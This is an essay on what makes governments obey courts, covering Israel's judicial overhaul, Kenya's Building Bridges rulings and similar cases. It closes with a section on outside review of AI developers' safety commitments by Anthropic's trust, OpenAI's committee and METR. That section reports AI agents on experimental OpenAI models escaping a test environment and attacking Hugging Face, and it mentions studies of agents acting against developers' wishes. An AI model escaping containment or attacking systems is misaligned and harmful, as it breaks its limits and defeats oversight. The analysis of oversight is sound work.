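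In an affidavit to the court that April, Bar wrote that Netanyahu had made clear that Bar should obey the prime minister and not the judges in a constitutional crisis. Netanyahu denied Bar's allegations. If Bar's account is accurate, Netanyahu thought the loyalty of agency chiefs could decide such a conflict and did not take that loyalty for granted.

Statements like these are easy to make, and a general or a company director might not keep to them. In Weingast's argument they still matter, because each one gives other officials a reason to raise their estimate of q. A police commander who has heard that the Mossad and the largest employers will follow the court has less reason to fear being alone in refusing an order. The business threat also amounts to outcasting, since companies would withhold production and tax revenue that the government needs.

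Israel's unions had already shown that they could carry out a threat. On 27 March 2023, after Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing his defence minister, who had asked him to pause the judicial legislation, the Histadrut called a general strike that stopped departures from the main airport. Netanyahu suspended the bill on judicial appointments that evening. A similar threat failed in July 2023, when more than 1,000 air force reservists said they would stop volunteering for duty if the Knesset passed the amendment on reasonableness. The coalition passed it within days.

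Both of those protests were against legislation, so neither shows whether strikers and soldiers would act to enforce a judgment. The Bar affair comes closer, because it involved a court order. Bar stayed in his post while the order was in force, and in late April 2025, after he had announced that he would leave in June, the cabinet cancelled his dismissal. The threats from business and the unions may have helped, but the cabinet was also about to get the vacancy it wanted. Such threats probably protect only the most visible rulings, since companies are unlikely to shut down the economy over something as obscure as a television regulator's quorum.

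A government can also replace the people in these posts. Netanyahu chose Bar's successor, David Zini, who took over in October 2025. What Bar would have done in a constitutional crisis is therefore a poor guide to what the Shin Bet would do now.

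## The view that courts are obeyed when obedience costs little

Fear of voters and the loyalty of officials both explain why a government that wants to ignore a court might not dare to. Sceptics doubt that governments often want to. They think judges mostly issue rulings that governments can obey without giving up much, and find ways to avoid rulings that would require a large sacrifice. If a government usually gains little by defying a ruling, even a weak penalty is enough to stop it.

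A long record of obedience would then be weak evidence of a court's power, because judges who never ruled against the government on anything important could have a perfect record.

### What independent courts add to written rights

If courts could make governments act against their interests, constitutional rights should be more effective in countries with independent courts. Chilton and Versteeg tested this in *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* for nine rights, including free expression, freedom from torture and healthcare. They compared constitutional promises with government conduct, which they measured by public spending for education and healthcare, and for the other rights by ratings drawn largely from US State Department and Amnesty International reports.

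Chilton and Versteeg first estimated how likely each country was to have a given right in its constitution, and matched similar cases with and without it. They then checked whether the written right made more difference where judges were independent and could review laws. The main analysis found no reliable sign of this for any of the nine rights. Constitutional rights to unionise, form parties and practise a religion were associated with better treatment, but independent courts did not reliably strengthen the link. Chilton and Versteeg attribute the better treatment to unions, parties and religious groups, which can organise resistance when a government breaks its promise.

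This is weaker evidence against courts than it may seem. The analysis of free expression has only 204 observations, each of one country in one year. The estimate for torture suggests that courts help, but it is too imprecise for us to be sure. Countries with independent courts also respect rights more in general, though apparently not because of their written promises. The study measured how governments treated people, not whether those governments obeyed court rulings.

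Chilton and Versteeg offer several explanations for their result. Governments retaliate against courts that obstruct them too often, and some abuses, such as secret torture, rarely come before a judge. As sceptics would expect, judges also use legal techniques to avoid or postpone major clashes, and they mostly decide in line with what the majority wants.

### How judges avoid being defied

In December 2008 Germany's parliament let police secretly monitor suspects' online activity, although the Federal Constitutional Court had struck down nearly the same provisions in a state law months earlier. *Pushing boundaries*, a study of that court, argues that passing such a law can help a government because it warns judges that the government may not back down.

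The study explains this with a model of a judge who thinks a law is unconstitutional. Let a be the harm she sees in leaving the law in force, k the damage to the court if the government defies it, and d the chance of defiance. If she upholds the law, she loses a. If she strikes it down and the government defies her, she loses a + k, because the law stays in force and the court is damaged. Her expected loss from striking it down is therefore d(a + k), which is smaller than a only if d is below a/(a + k).

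With a at 10 and k at 30, that threshold is one in four. A judge who puts the chance of defiance at 30% therefore upholds a law she believes is unconstitutional. The government has no adverse ruling to defy, so the court's record of being obeyed stays intact.

The study then examined 417 provisions of federal laws passed between 1977 and 2015. The court struck down 213 of them. When only opposition members had warned that a provision was unconstitutional, the court was about 10 percentage points more likely to strike it down than when nobody had. When members of the governing parties had also warned of this, the court was about 21 points less likely to strike it down than when only the opposition had. If judges cared only about the law, we would expect the opposite, since politicians rarely accuse their own side of breaking the constitution without good reason.

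However, governing members had objected to only 34 of the provisions, and the same coalition was still in office when the court ruled in just 18 of those cases. In the other 16, the coalition was no longer in power to defy the ruling. The model also predicts that the court's strike rate will level off as the warnings get stronger, but the rate fell, so something else may explain part of the drop.

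Whether judges ought to behave this way is a separate question. Mann (2018), in *Non-ideal theory of constitutional adjudication*, calls a case "institutionally hard" when constitutional principle conflicts with the court's own safety. Mann complains that constitutional theorists mostly ignore such pressure, while many political scientists treat judges purely as strategists. Others praise a judge's "statesmanship" afterwards without saying what the next judge should do.

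Mann's alternative draws on the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between the principles of a just society and the question of how to act when conditions are far from just. In Mann's view, a court may sometimes compromise, but it needs principles for compromise that strengthen its commitment to the constitution. One of Mann's examples is a 2015 Israeli ruling on a law against calls to boycott the country. The judges struck down the section on punitive damages and upheld the rest, when members of the governing coalition wanted to let the Knesset override the court.

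This is a reasonable defence of an occasional compromise. It is harder to apply to a court that compromises every time, because the court may never get a better time to use the authority it is preserving. Outsiders will also struggle to check whether judges are following such principles, because a judge who admitted to upholding a law out of fear would encourage more threats.

### Rulings that need nothing from the loser

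Judges can also lower the risk of defiance by issuing a self-executing ruling, which takes effect without the losing side having to do anything. If they instead order the loser to spend money, issue a document or dismiss someone, the ruling has no practical effect until the loser complies.

Researchers who study the US Supreme Court make a similar distinction. They call a case "vertical" if lower courts can carry out the ruling, as in criminal law and civil liability, and "lateral" if the justices need help from people outside the courts. According to *The Supreme Court is constrained by public opinion* (American Journal of Political Science, 2015), rulings in vertical cases tend to change behaviour whatever the public thinks of them, because lower courts overwhelmingly follow precedent. *The Semiconstrained Court* (Hall, 2014) argues that outside pressure influences the justices partly because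 they fear nobody will carry out their decisions.

Israel's Amendment No. 3 was a vertical case in this sense. It barred judges from considering whether a minister's decision was reasonable, so judges were the people who had been obeying it. Once the court declared it void on 1 January 2024, judges hearing petitions against ministers could consider reasonableness again, and no minister had to sign or pay for anything. Even if the cabinet had announced that the amendment was still in force, judges would have gone on applying the reasonableness standard. Ministers could have defied the court in practice only by disobeying a later ruling against one of their decisions.

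The Kenyan rulings required slightly more cooperation, because the electoral commission had to obey them, though it could do so by not holding the referendum. To go ahead, Kenyatta would have had to persuade the commissioners to break an order addressed to them, or organise a national vote without them. He would then have needed judges to apply the new text.

A losing government can resist a ruling more easily when it still controls a step in putting the ruling into effect. Chilton and Versteeg describe how Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down some of the government's changes to the tribunal in 2015 and 2016, and the government refused to publish the rulings. A government that controls official publication can try to withhold a ruling's legal effect, even though striking down a law seems to require no further action.

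### Narrow grounds, timing and partial remedies

Kenya's Supreme Court stopped the amendments on a narrow ground and sided with the government on several other points, including the basic structure doctrine and civil suits against a sitting president. The justices gave legal reasons for these rulings. Observers, such as the experts who called the judgment politically astute, have suggested that the justices were also trying to make defeat easier to accept.

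The order of the rulings is evidence against the idea that the government obeyed mainly because the grounds were narrow. The High Court's judgment was the broadest of the three and the most insulting to Kenyatta, since it found that he had personally breached the constitution. It also came 15 months before the election, when a referendum would still have been useful to him. His government obeyed it anyway, though the appeal made this easier, because the government was only postponing its plan while it waited to see if a higher court would allow it. When the Supreme Court ruled in March 2022, the election was about four months away, so obeying meant giving up much less.

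The earlier rulings may also have influenced the justices. Strayhorn (2023), in *Lower Courts in Interbranch Conflict*, models a dispute in which a lower court rules against a government first. The high court may then back the lower court in a conflict it would have preferred to avoid, because failing to do so could expose all judges to reprisals. The first ruling can also reveal whether the public is paying attention and would support the courts. Strayhorn notes that the US Supreme Court was agreeing with a lower court in about 53% of the cases in which it overturned a federal law.

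In the model, the top court can decline to hear a case, as the US Supreme Court can, so the model may not fit Kenya closely. Still, by March 2022 Kenya's Supreme Court justices had seen the government obey two rulings against it over ten months, so they had good reason to think it would obey a third.

In Israel, the deadline for retired judges to rule explains the timing of the January 2024 judgment better than strategy does. The court had also heard the case before the war started, so it could not have planned to rule during one. But the war probably made it harder for Levin to confront the judges.

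The ruling two days later on a prime minister's incapacity looks more like a strategic decision, because postponing that amendment kept Netanyahu in office and let the coalition keep its text. The judges gave a legal reason for the milder remedy, but an observer could equally suspect that they wanted to avoid a confrontation.

But if the majority had mainly wanted to avoid conflict, it would probably have chosen a milder remedy for Amendment No. 3 too. It rejected both a narrow reading and a postponement.

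Published judgments may not show everything a court does to avoid a confrontation. Dotan, in *Judicial Rhetoric, Government Lawyers, and Human Rights*, studied Israel's Supreme Court during the Intifada, the Palestinian uprising, and argues that researchers should compare what judges say in public with out-of-court settlements. A court whose judgments look timid may have obtained more than they show, so counting only rulings could make the sceptical view look stronger than it is.

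### Whether obedience was really cheap

Kenyatta gave up a great deal when he obeyed the courts, since he had worked on the Building Bridges plan for most of his second term.

A sceptic could reply that defying the ruling would have hurt the president even more, because he would have had to organise a referendum without the electoral commission. But that is different from saying that obedience costs little, since a ruling can do the loser great harm and still require nothing from him. That view is therefore too loose a description of the Kenyan case, in which the president lost a lot but had little opportunity to refuse. He had so little opportunity only because the commission would not act, which brings back the argument about officials.

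A Colombian case raises the same difficulty. In 2010 the Constitutional Court stopped a referendum that could have let Álvaro Uribe, a popular and powerful president, run for a third term, and he left office. Landau attributes this to the weakness of Uribe's party. Many politicians supported him because he was popular and had jobs to hand out, and once he seemed unlikely to stay, they began competing to replace him. Landau thinks courts in Venezuela, Ecuador and Nicaragua had less chance of dividing a government because the leaders there controlled more unified movements. What the president stood to lose does not explain the difference, since a president in any of these countries would have lost his office.

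The Israeli ruling of 1 January 2024 was easy to obey partly because it required nothing of the government at the time. Each later ruling that a decision is unreasonable, however, may require a minister to reverse it. In the Deri case a year earlier, Netanyahu had to dismiss an ally whose party he needed. A government could accept the return of the reasonableness standard in principle and still resist when judges applied it to something it cared about.

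The most serious objection to judicial caution is that it leaves people without protection when they most need it. If judges uphold every law that a determined government cares about, ministers will learn to appear determined so that their laws are upheld. The Federal Judicial Center's finding that Americans respect judicial decisions in nearly all cases would also be less reassuring, because it excludes rulings that judges were too worried to issue.

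### What happens when a government has to act

Testing the three explanations against each other would require tracking, for several years, whether a united government obeys court orders to take burdensome action. If voters enforce rulings, governments should obey more often when the public is watching and disapproves of defiance. If officials and outside parties enforce them, obedience should depend on how many of them the government needs and which side they take. If sceptics are right, obedience should fall as orders become more burdensome, even when the public is watching and the government's own lawyers side with the court. The Building Bridges rulings cannot settle this, because they stopped constitutional amendments and did not order the government to do anything burdensome.

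Israel's courts have issued more orders that test this view, and its governments have a poor record of obeying some of them. Cook reports in *Israeli government faces contempt case for ignoring Arab rights* that Yehudit Karp, a former deputy attorney general, compiled a list of 12 recent rulings that the government had refused to implement. One ruling, which led to a contempt case, required the government to stop favouring Jewish communities over much poorer Arab towns in its budgets. Although this was worded as an order to stop, the government could obey it only by changing how it distributed money.

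Reichman University has also published a list of unimplemented rulings, including a 2017 decision that the state must give prisoners and detainees a minimum amount of living space. Al-Monitor (2018) reported that Justice Hanan Meltzer told the state, "Our verdict was not a recommendation," when he rebuked it in March 2018 for continuing to evade the ruling.

The dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox men into the army comes closest to a proper test of this view. In *The government isn’t just dodging the Haredi draft, it’s dodging the law*, published in The Times of Israel, a lawyer argues that for years the government asked for extensions and set up committees instead of carrying out the court's rulings. He adds that the state's lawyers helped it do so until Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara refused to continue.

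On 19 November 2025 the court ordered the government to produce an effective enforcement plan within 45 days. The government did not, and the petitioners asked the judges to hold it in contempt. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Should the Court Manage the Draft of the Ultra-Orthodox?* concluded that the court had only bad options and might have to take over part of the executive's job.

| Israeli ruling | What the government had to do | Early response |
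|---|---|---|
| Amendment No. 3 is void (2024) | Nothing | Ministers criticised the ruling; judges regained the standard |
| Deri cannot be a minister (2023) | Dismiss him | Netanyahu dismissed him within four days |
| Prisoners need more living space (2017) | Build, move or release | A judge was still complaining of evasion in March 2018 |
| The state must enforce the draft (2025) | Produce a plan within 45 days | The government missed the deadline |

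The draft case supports the sceptics fairly well. The dispute was prominent, the order had a clear deadline and the attorney general had stopped defending the delays, yet the government did not produce a plan. Netanyahu had long relied on ultra-Orthodox parties for his majority, and obeying could have lost him their support. But the argument about voters can also explain the government's disobedience, if the voters he most needed wanted him to disobey. The Deri case is evidence against the sceptics, since Netanyahu quickly obeyed an unwelcome order to act, although he could dismiss Deri and still keep Deri's party in his coalition.

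These examples cannot show how often Israeli governments obey burdensome orders. People compile lists of unimplemented rulings to expose failures, so the lists leave out orders that a government carried out without resistance. A fair count would include every order issued in a period, record what each one required and roughly how burdensome it was, and check whether the government had complied after one, two and five years.

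Two South African rulings show why a record of compliance has to include its cost. Chilton and Versteeg report that the government never fully implemented a judgment on the right to housing, but did implement one on antiviral drugs for people with HIV. Researchers attribute the difference to the Treatment Action Campaign, an organisation that kept pressing for the drugs, while no comparable group followed up on the housing case. That fits the argument that outside parties decide whether a ruling takes effect, but housing also costs much more than medicine, which may explain some of the difference.

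## Whether obeyed rulings protect a reviewer from retaliation

Governments in Israel and Kenya obeyed several rulings that they openly resented. Their judges were not necessarily safe from retaliation, though.

The three explanations of obedience lead to different expectations about retaliation. If voters protect courts, as Vanberg argued, they should also punish an attack on the judges, so a court that governments usually obey should be fairly secure. If obedience depends on officials and outside parties, a record of it is less reassuring. Officials can refuse to carry out an unlawful plan, but a minister can leave a judge's seat empty without their help. Sceptics would expect retaliation once a court starts issuing rulings that harm the government's interests.

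A government can also gain by retaliating against a court when it would lose by defying a ruling. In the earlier example, defiance was worth 10 to the government, but it would lose 40 if the public noticed, so at even odds it did better to obey. Suppose the same government expects ten more cases of equal importance, and leaving a few of the court's seats unfilled would cut its chance of losing each one from 60% to 40%. That is worth 10 × 10 × 0.2, or 20. If the public has a one in ten chance of noticing the vacancies, the expected penalty is 40 × 0.1, or 4, and the government gains 16. The numbers are invented, but a change in a court's membership does affect every later case, and the public can easily miss an appointment that never happens.

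### Appointments that never happened

Kenyatta left six judges out of his appointments in June 2021, while his government was obeying the High Court's order against the Building Bridges referendum. He would have needed the electoral commission to hold the referendum, but he could leave out the judges by himself.

President Kenyatta's motive for not appointing the six judges is uncertain. He was already quarrelling with the judiciary before the Building Bridges case, so he might have left them out whatever the High Court had decided. If he meant to intimidate other judges, he failed, because two higher courts later ruled against him.

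Israel's justice minister, Yariv Levin, kept seats empty for much longer. The committee that selects Israel's judges includes politicians, Supreme Court justices and, under the rules Levin inherited, representatives of the Israel Bar Association. *Four years on, Levin’s judicial overhaul leaves Israel divided* (Zimuky, 2026) reports that the justices on the committee vetoed his two preferred candidates for the Supreme Court. Both were legal scholars who had never served as judges, and the justices thought they fell short of the professional standard. Levin would not accept the existing rules, and by July 2026 the court had gained no new justices during his tenure and had only 11 justices for 15 seats.

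Hayut and Baron, whose votes decided the ruling on Amendment No. 3, had held two of those empty seats. A minister can therefore change what a court decides by leaving seats empty, if the judges who retired tended to vote against him.

Levin argues that the judges used their veto to keep out people who thought differently. He has a point, since sitting judges who can block new members may end up choosing people like themselves. But the committee's rules let both sides block appointments, and the seats stayed empty while they disagreed. This suited the government better than the court, which had more cases and fewer judges.

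Levin also stopped convening the committee to fill vacancies in the lower courts. On 1 June 2026 the Supreme Court ordered him to convene it. The Jerusalem Post quotes the judges as also finding "severe harm" to their own court's ability to do its work. But they said only that Levin and the other committee members would do well to try harder to reach an understanding on the four Supreme Court seats. Levin called the decision "patently illegal" and accused the judges of taking over the committee.

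The order seems to have worked where it was specific. In September, 79 judges and senior registrars took office after an 18-month freeze, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Yariv Levin vows to reshape Supreme Court if Right wins Israeli elections*. The Supreme Court still had only 11 justices in October. Judges could order the committee to meet, but they could not make its members agree on a candidate. A guaranteed budget, which reformers often recommend to protect courts, would not have helped, because the posts existed and the committee had not filled them.

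Levin had spent years developing his plan, and he announced it two weeks before the Deri ruling and a year before the January 2024 ruling on Amendment No. 3. Those rulings therefore probably did not cause his campaign against the court, but the government's obedience to them did not end it either.

### A court president the minister would not recognise

The Supreme Court also had no permanent president for 16 months after Hayut retired. Levin lacked a majority on the committee for his own candidate, so he refused to hold a vote until the court ordered him to. The committee then chose Isaac Amit on 26 January 2025. Levin called the choice illegitimate, and he and Netanyahu stayed away from the swearing-in, as International IDEA's *Israel* (2025) reports.

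Levin did no more than the order required. He convened the committee, but he and the committee's two other coalition members boycotted the session. Afterwards he refused to sign Amit's appointment or publish it in the official gazette. His lawyer later told the court that Amit was not lawfully president, partly because Levin had done neither.

Sharon's *In scathing rebuke, High Court rules Levin must cooperate with Court President* reports that three justices unanimously rejected Levin's argument in June 2026, holding that the signature and publication were formalities that gave a minister no veto. They also pointed out that he had recognised Noam Sohlberg, whom the committee had elected deputy president in the same session. If too few members had attended to elect Amit, as Levin claimed, Sohlberg's election had the same defect. Sohlberg had sided with the government over Amendment No. 3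 and Amit had not, which may explain Levin's different treatment of them better than his legal argument does. Two of the three justices, Alex Stein and Yechiel Kasher, had also voted to leave that amendment in force.

The judges ordered Levin to work with Amit on appointments that required both of them, including the presidents of lower courts and judges on parole boards. They gave priority to the district courts in Beersheba and Haifa, which were short five and three judges respectively. Levin replied that he would work with the Supreme Court's president "when there is one".

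Amit had presided over the court and heard cases all along, including the dispute over the television regulator, because the other judges and the court's staff treated him as president. Levin's refusal did more damage to tasks that needed Levin's participation. The argument about officials explains both results, since Amit could rely on the people around him for everything except what the law required Levin to do.

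### The attempt to dismiss the attorney general

Attorney General Gali Baharav-Miara had made court rulings easier to enforce by telling ministers and officials that the rulings bound them. Removing her would have weakened the court even if all its judges had stayed in office.

Israeli attorneys general serve six-year terms, and a government that wants to dismiss one early must involve a five-member public committee, according to The Jerusalem Post. The cabinet passed a vote of no confidence in Attorney General Baharav-Miara in March 2025, then tried to remove her by a different procedure and voted unanimously to dismiss her that August. The Media Line's *Israel’s High Court Blocks Government’s Firing of Attorney General* reports that within an hour the Supreme Court froze the decision, barred the government from naming a replacement and ordered that her legal opinions remain binding.

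Seven justices voided the dismissal on 14 December 2025. They held that the government could not change the established procedure in this way and found many other defects in its actions, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli Supreme Court rules against government's dismissal of attorney general* (2025). Baharav-Miara stayed in office and was still opposing the cabinet in July 2026.

Her fixed term helped because it gave the judges a clear rule to apply. The ruling also needed little enforcement, since she already held the post and her staff only had to keep working for her. Tenure protects an official less when nobody acts on a ruling that a dismissal is unlawful. In 2012 Sri Lanka's parliament impeached the chief justice after her court found parts of a government bill unconstitutional. Chilton and Versteeg report that the president removed her even though an appeal court had ruled the impeachment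 process illegal.

The court blocked Baharav-Miara's dismissal, but this did not guarantee that ministers would listen to her, and the government could still reduce what she was able to do. The Israel Democracy Institute complains that Levin does not recognise her legal opinions, openly acts against them and refuses to cooperate with her, in breach of a court injunction. The coalition also passed a law that significantly weakened her role.

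### Who controls the body that appoints judges

In March 2025 the Knesset passed Amendment No. 4 to Basic Law: The Judiciary, which removed the Bar Association's representatives from the judicial selection committee. It also gave politicians and their appointees a larger share of the committee's votes and decisive weight in selecting Supreme Court justices. Supporters said this would make the judiciary more representative. Opponents, including Baharav-Miara, warned that judges who owed their posts to politicians would be less willing to rule against them.

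The change was due to take effect only with the next Knesset. This delay made it harder to accuse the coalition of writing rules for its own immediate benefit, but it also meant the coalition's opponents might be the first to use them.

Levin told a conference shortly before the 2026 election that two-thirds of the Supreme Court's justices would be replaced in the coming term. That would be ten of the 15 justices, and eight make a majority. If he was right, a government that controlled the committee could change the court's majority within a few years without dismissing anyone. Security of tenure, which Hamilton thought the best protection for judges, would not prevent this.

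Poland's government went further than refusing to publish the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings. It also refused to swear in tribunal judges whom the previous government had appointed before the October 2015 election, as Chilton and Versteeg describe. It changed the quorum the tribunal needed for a valid decision, and by 2018 it had complete control of the tribunal.

Like Polish ministers, the Israeli minister Levin withheld a signature and an official publication. In Israel, the swearing-in took place without him and other judges accepted the result. Poland's government controlled enough of the formal steps to keep the new judges out and deny legal effect to rulings in their favour. This difference probably mattered more than the wording of either country's guarantees of judicial independence.

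A perfect record of obedience can therefore result from successful retaliation as well as from cautious judges. The same problem affects compliance statistics, where some dictatorships score well because they control their judges.

Many countries have tried to keep appointments away from ministers by creating a judicial council, a body that manages judges' appointments, promotions and discipline. Across 47 countries in and around Europe between 1945 and 2025, having such a council was not reliably associated with greater obedience to courts. Giving a council more power over judges' careers went with less government compliance where politicians dominated the council, but with more where judges held a clear majority. Free media and clean elections had a large positive association with compliance, which gives some support to the view that governments obey courts when voters are watching.

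These are associations, based largely on experts' ratings of whether governments follow important rulings they dislike. Governments design the councils, so a government that already intends to respect judges may be more willing to create an independent one. A council with a majority of judges may still lack independence, since judges can be loyal to politicians or bargain with them for promotion. Nordic countries achieve high compliance without such councils.

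Poland's National Council of the Judiciary kept its extensive powers over judges' careers after 2015, but the government changed how the council's judicial members were chosen and so gained influence over promotions. Judges could still decide routine cases, and the state carried out many of their decisions, but a judge who ruled against the government in a political case had more to fear. Amendment No. 4 would move Israel's committee in the same direction by giving politicians more control of it while leaving it powerful.

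### The election of October 2026

Israelis voted on 27 October 2026. Levin had promised "different Supreme Court justices" in the next term if the right won. The two largest parties opposing Netanyahu's bloc, Yashar and Beyachad, promised instead to repeal Amendment No. 4, according to Ettinger, Halabi and colleagues (2026), in *Israel election 2026*. Yashar was led by the former military chief Gadi Eisenkot.

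Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats and its opponents won 67. The argument about public support predicts this kind of penalty, but it is hard to know how much the courts had to do with it. Xinhua's *Can Eisenkot form Israeli gov't after getting mandate?* (2026) also mentions the Gaza war and mass protests over the government's failure to prevent the Hamas attack of October 2023. A voter angry about the attack could have helped protect the judges without thinking about them.

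The new majority began work on the repeal before it had formed a government. On 17 November it replaced the Knesset's speaker, Amir Ohana, which gave it much more control over the agenda. The next day, the bills to repeal Amendment No. 4 and the law weakening the attorney general passed preliminary readings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws*. Levin said restoring the Bar Association's representatives would be corrupt because of their conflicts of interest. His objection deserves an answer, because practising lawyers would again help choose judges they might later appear before.

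On 30 November the bill to repeal Amendment No. 4 passed its first reading by 60 votes to four. The Jerusalem Post's *Bill to repeal Judicial Selection Committee changes passes first reading* notes that the bill went back to committee and still needed second and third readings. The amendment was therefore still law in early December.

The government had not yet changed either. Eisenkot told the president on 6 December that he had formed a government, but he still had to win a confidence vote in the Knesset, according to Globes' *Eisenkot tells President Herzog he has formed a gov't* (2026). Netanyahu remained caretaker prime minister in the meantime. Eisenkot also faced resistance from some potential partners, who refused to depend on the two predominantly Arab parties that held 19 of the 67 seats.

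If the new majority completes the repeal, it will give up influence it could have used itself. Amendment No. 4 would give the majority's politicians decisive weight in filling the four empty seats and any others that fell vacant during the term. New governments are not always so restrained. Chilton and Versteeg point out that courts in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan helped remove authoritarian leaders in the early 2000s, and the governments that followed stripped those courts of much of their power.

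A repeal would also be as easy to reverse as most changes to a Basic Law. Yisrael Beytenu, an opposition party, wants a full constitution that voters would approve in a referendum and that the Knesset could amend only with 80 votes. Neither Netanyahu's 53 seats nor his opponents' 67 would be enough to amend it.

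## Who reviews AI developers' safety commitments and what their findings set in motion

An AI developer can change its safety framework even more easily than the Knesset can change a Basic Law. The company writes the document, its managers or directors approve each new version, and nobody outside the company has to agree. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have a framework and follow it, but the developers still decide much of what it contains and when to revise it.

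Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave up an important commitment this way. In September 2023, it announced its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. In the new version, Anthropic also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk.

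Anthropic may be right about competition, and it explained the change openly. But a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company that made it, and Anthropic, which stood to lose from pausing, withdrew the promise itself. Nobody outside Anthropic had the authority to rule that the 2023 commitment still applied.

### Reviewers inside the company

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appoints the committee's members from among its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about the committee in return for not objecting to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's framework would allow the release.

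Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, says the agreement with California is binding and requires a committee to review each model's safety and security. The Foundation's directors therefore cannot simply abolish the committee, as they could have in 2024. They can still choose its members, who therefore have less protection than Israel's attorney general had under her fixed term.

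The power to halt a release is also of little use when a model does harm before anyone has decided to release it. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The committee could perhaps have demanded stricter testing conditions in advance, but it could not have stopped an attack that the company had not noticed.

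Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct form of control. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect some of the company's directors. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, the trust would gain the right, in stages, to elect a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, so management cannot appoint its own overseers. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

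The trust cannot stop a release or cancel a change of policy. If the trustees disapprove of either, they can elect different directors, who can overrule the chief executive or dismiss him, as OpenAI's board briefly did to Sam Altman in November 2023. Like voters' power over a government, this works slowly and is too blunt for most disputes. The 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy also required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, so the trustees had a chance to object. Version 3.0 removed the promise to pause, whatever advice the trustees gave.

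### METR and the reviewers a developer invites

Some developers also let outsiders examine their work. The best-known of these reviewers is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and says they have given it access and free use of their models. Its budget comes from other sources. According to METR's *Updates*, by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Developers can't cut that budget, but they can refuse to give METR access.

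An invited reviewer's findings can lead to changes. People from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents in 2026, and OpenAI then widened that monitoring.

METR's dealings with Anthropic show more clearly what happens when the reviewer and the company disagree. Anthropic's risk reports include a section on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters because a developer whose models help build better models might advance faster than anyone can make those models safe. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed that section of the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and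 because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

A reviewer that depends on invitations has a reason to be gentle, much like a judge who fears defiance. METR kept its access despite its criticism, though, and in August Anthropic let it in for a much longer examination. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

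METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this mainly on an index of test scores that Anthropic maintains. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

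The estimate is rather uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR said the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are. Lorica adds that tasks with clear answers may be a poor guide to messier work.

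### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR was able to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

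That is a reasonable concern, since details of how one company speeds up its research could help others do the same. But withholding them leaves readers to take METR's word for a finding that METR calls uncertain. When Israel's Supreme Court voided Amendment No. 3, critics could attack its reasoning because the court had published it in full. METR's readers, including any politician or journalist who might want to act on its findings, have much less to examine.

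Reviews can be published with less redaction than this. Earlier in 2026, METR ran a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The November assessment, however, probably dealt with a more commercially sensitive subject.

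### A disputed threshold and the filing of 10 November

Anthropic had published its own estimate in August. It said Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...".

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also stated that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

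The two statements are compatible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the public wording made Anthropic look further from an important line than its private figures suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and thought the August report had understated the acceleration.

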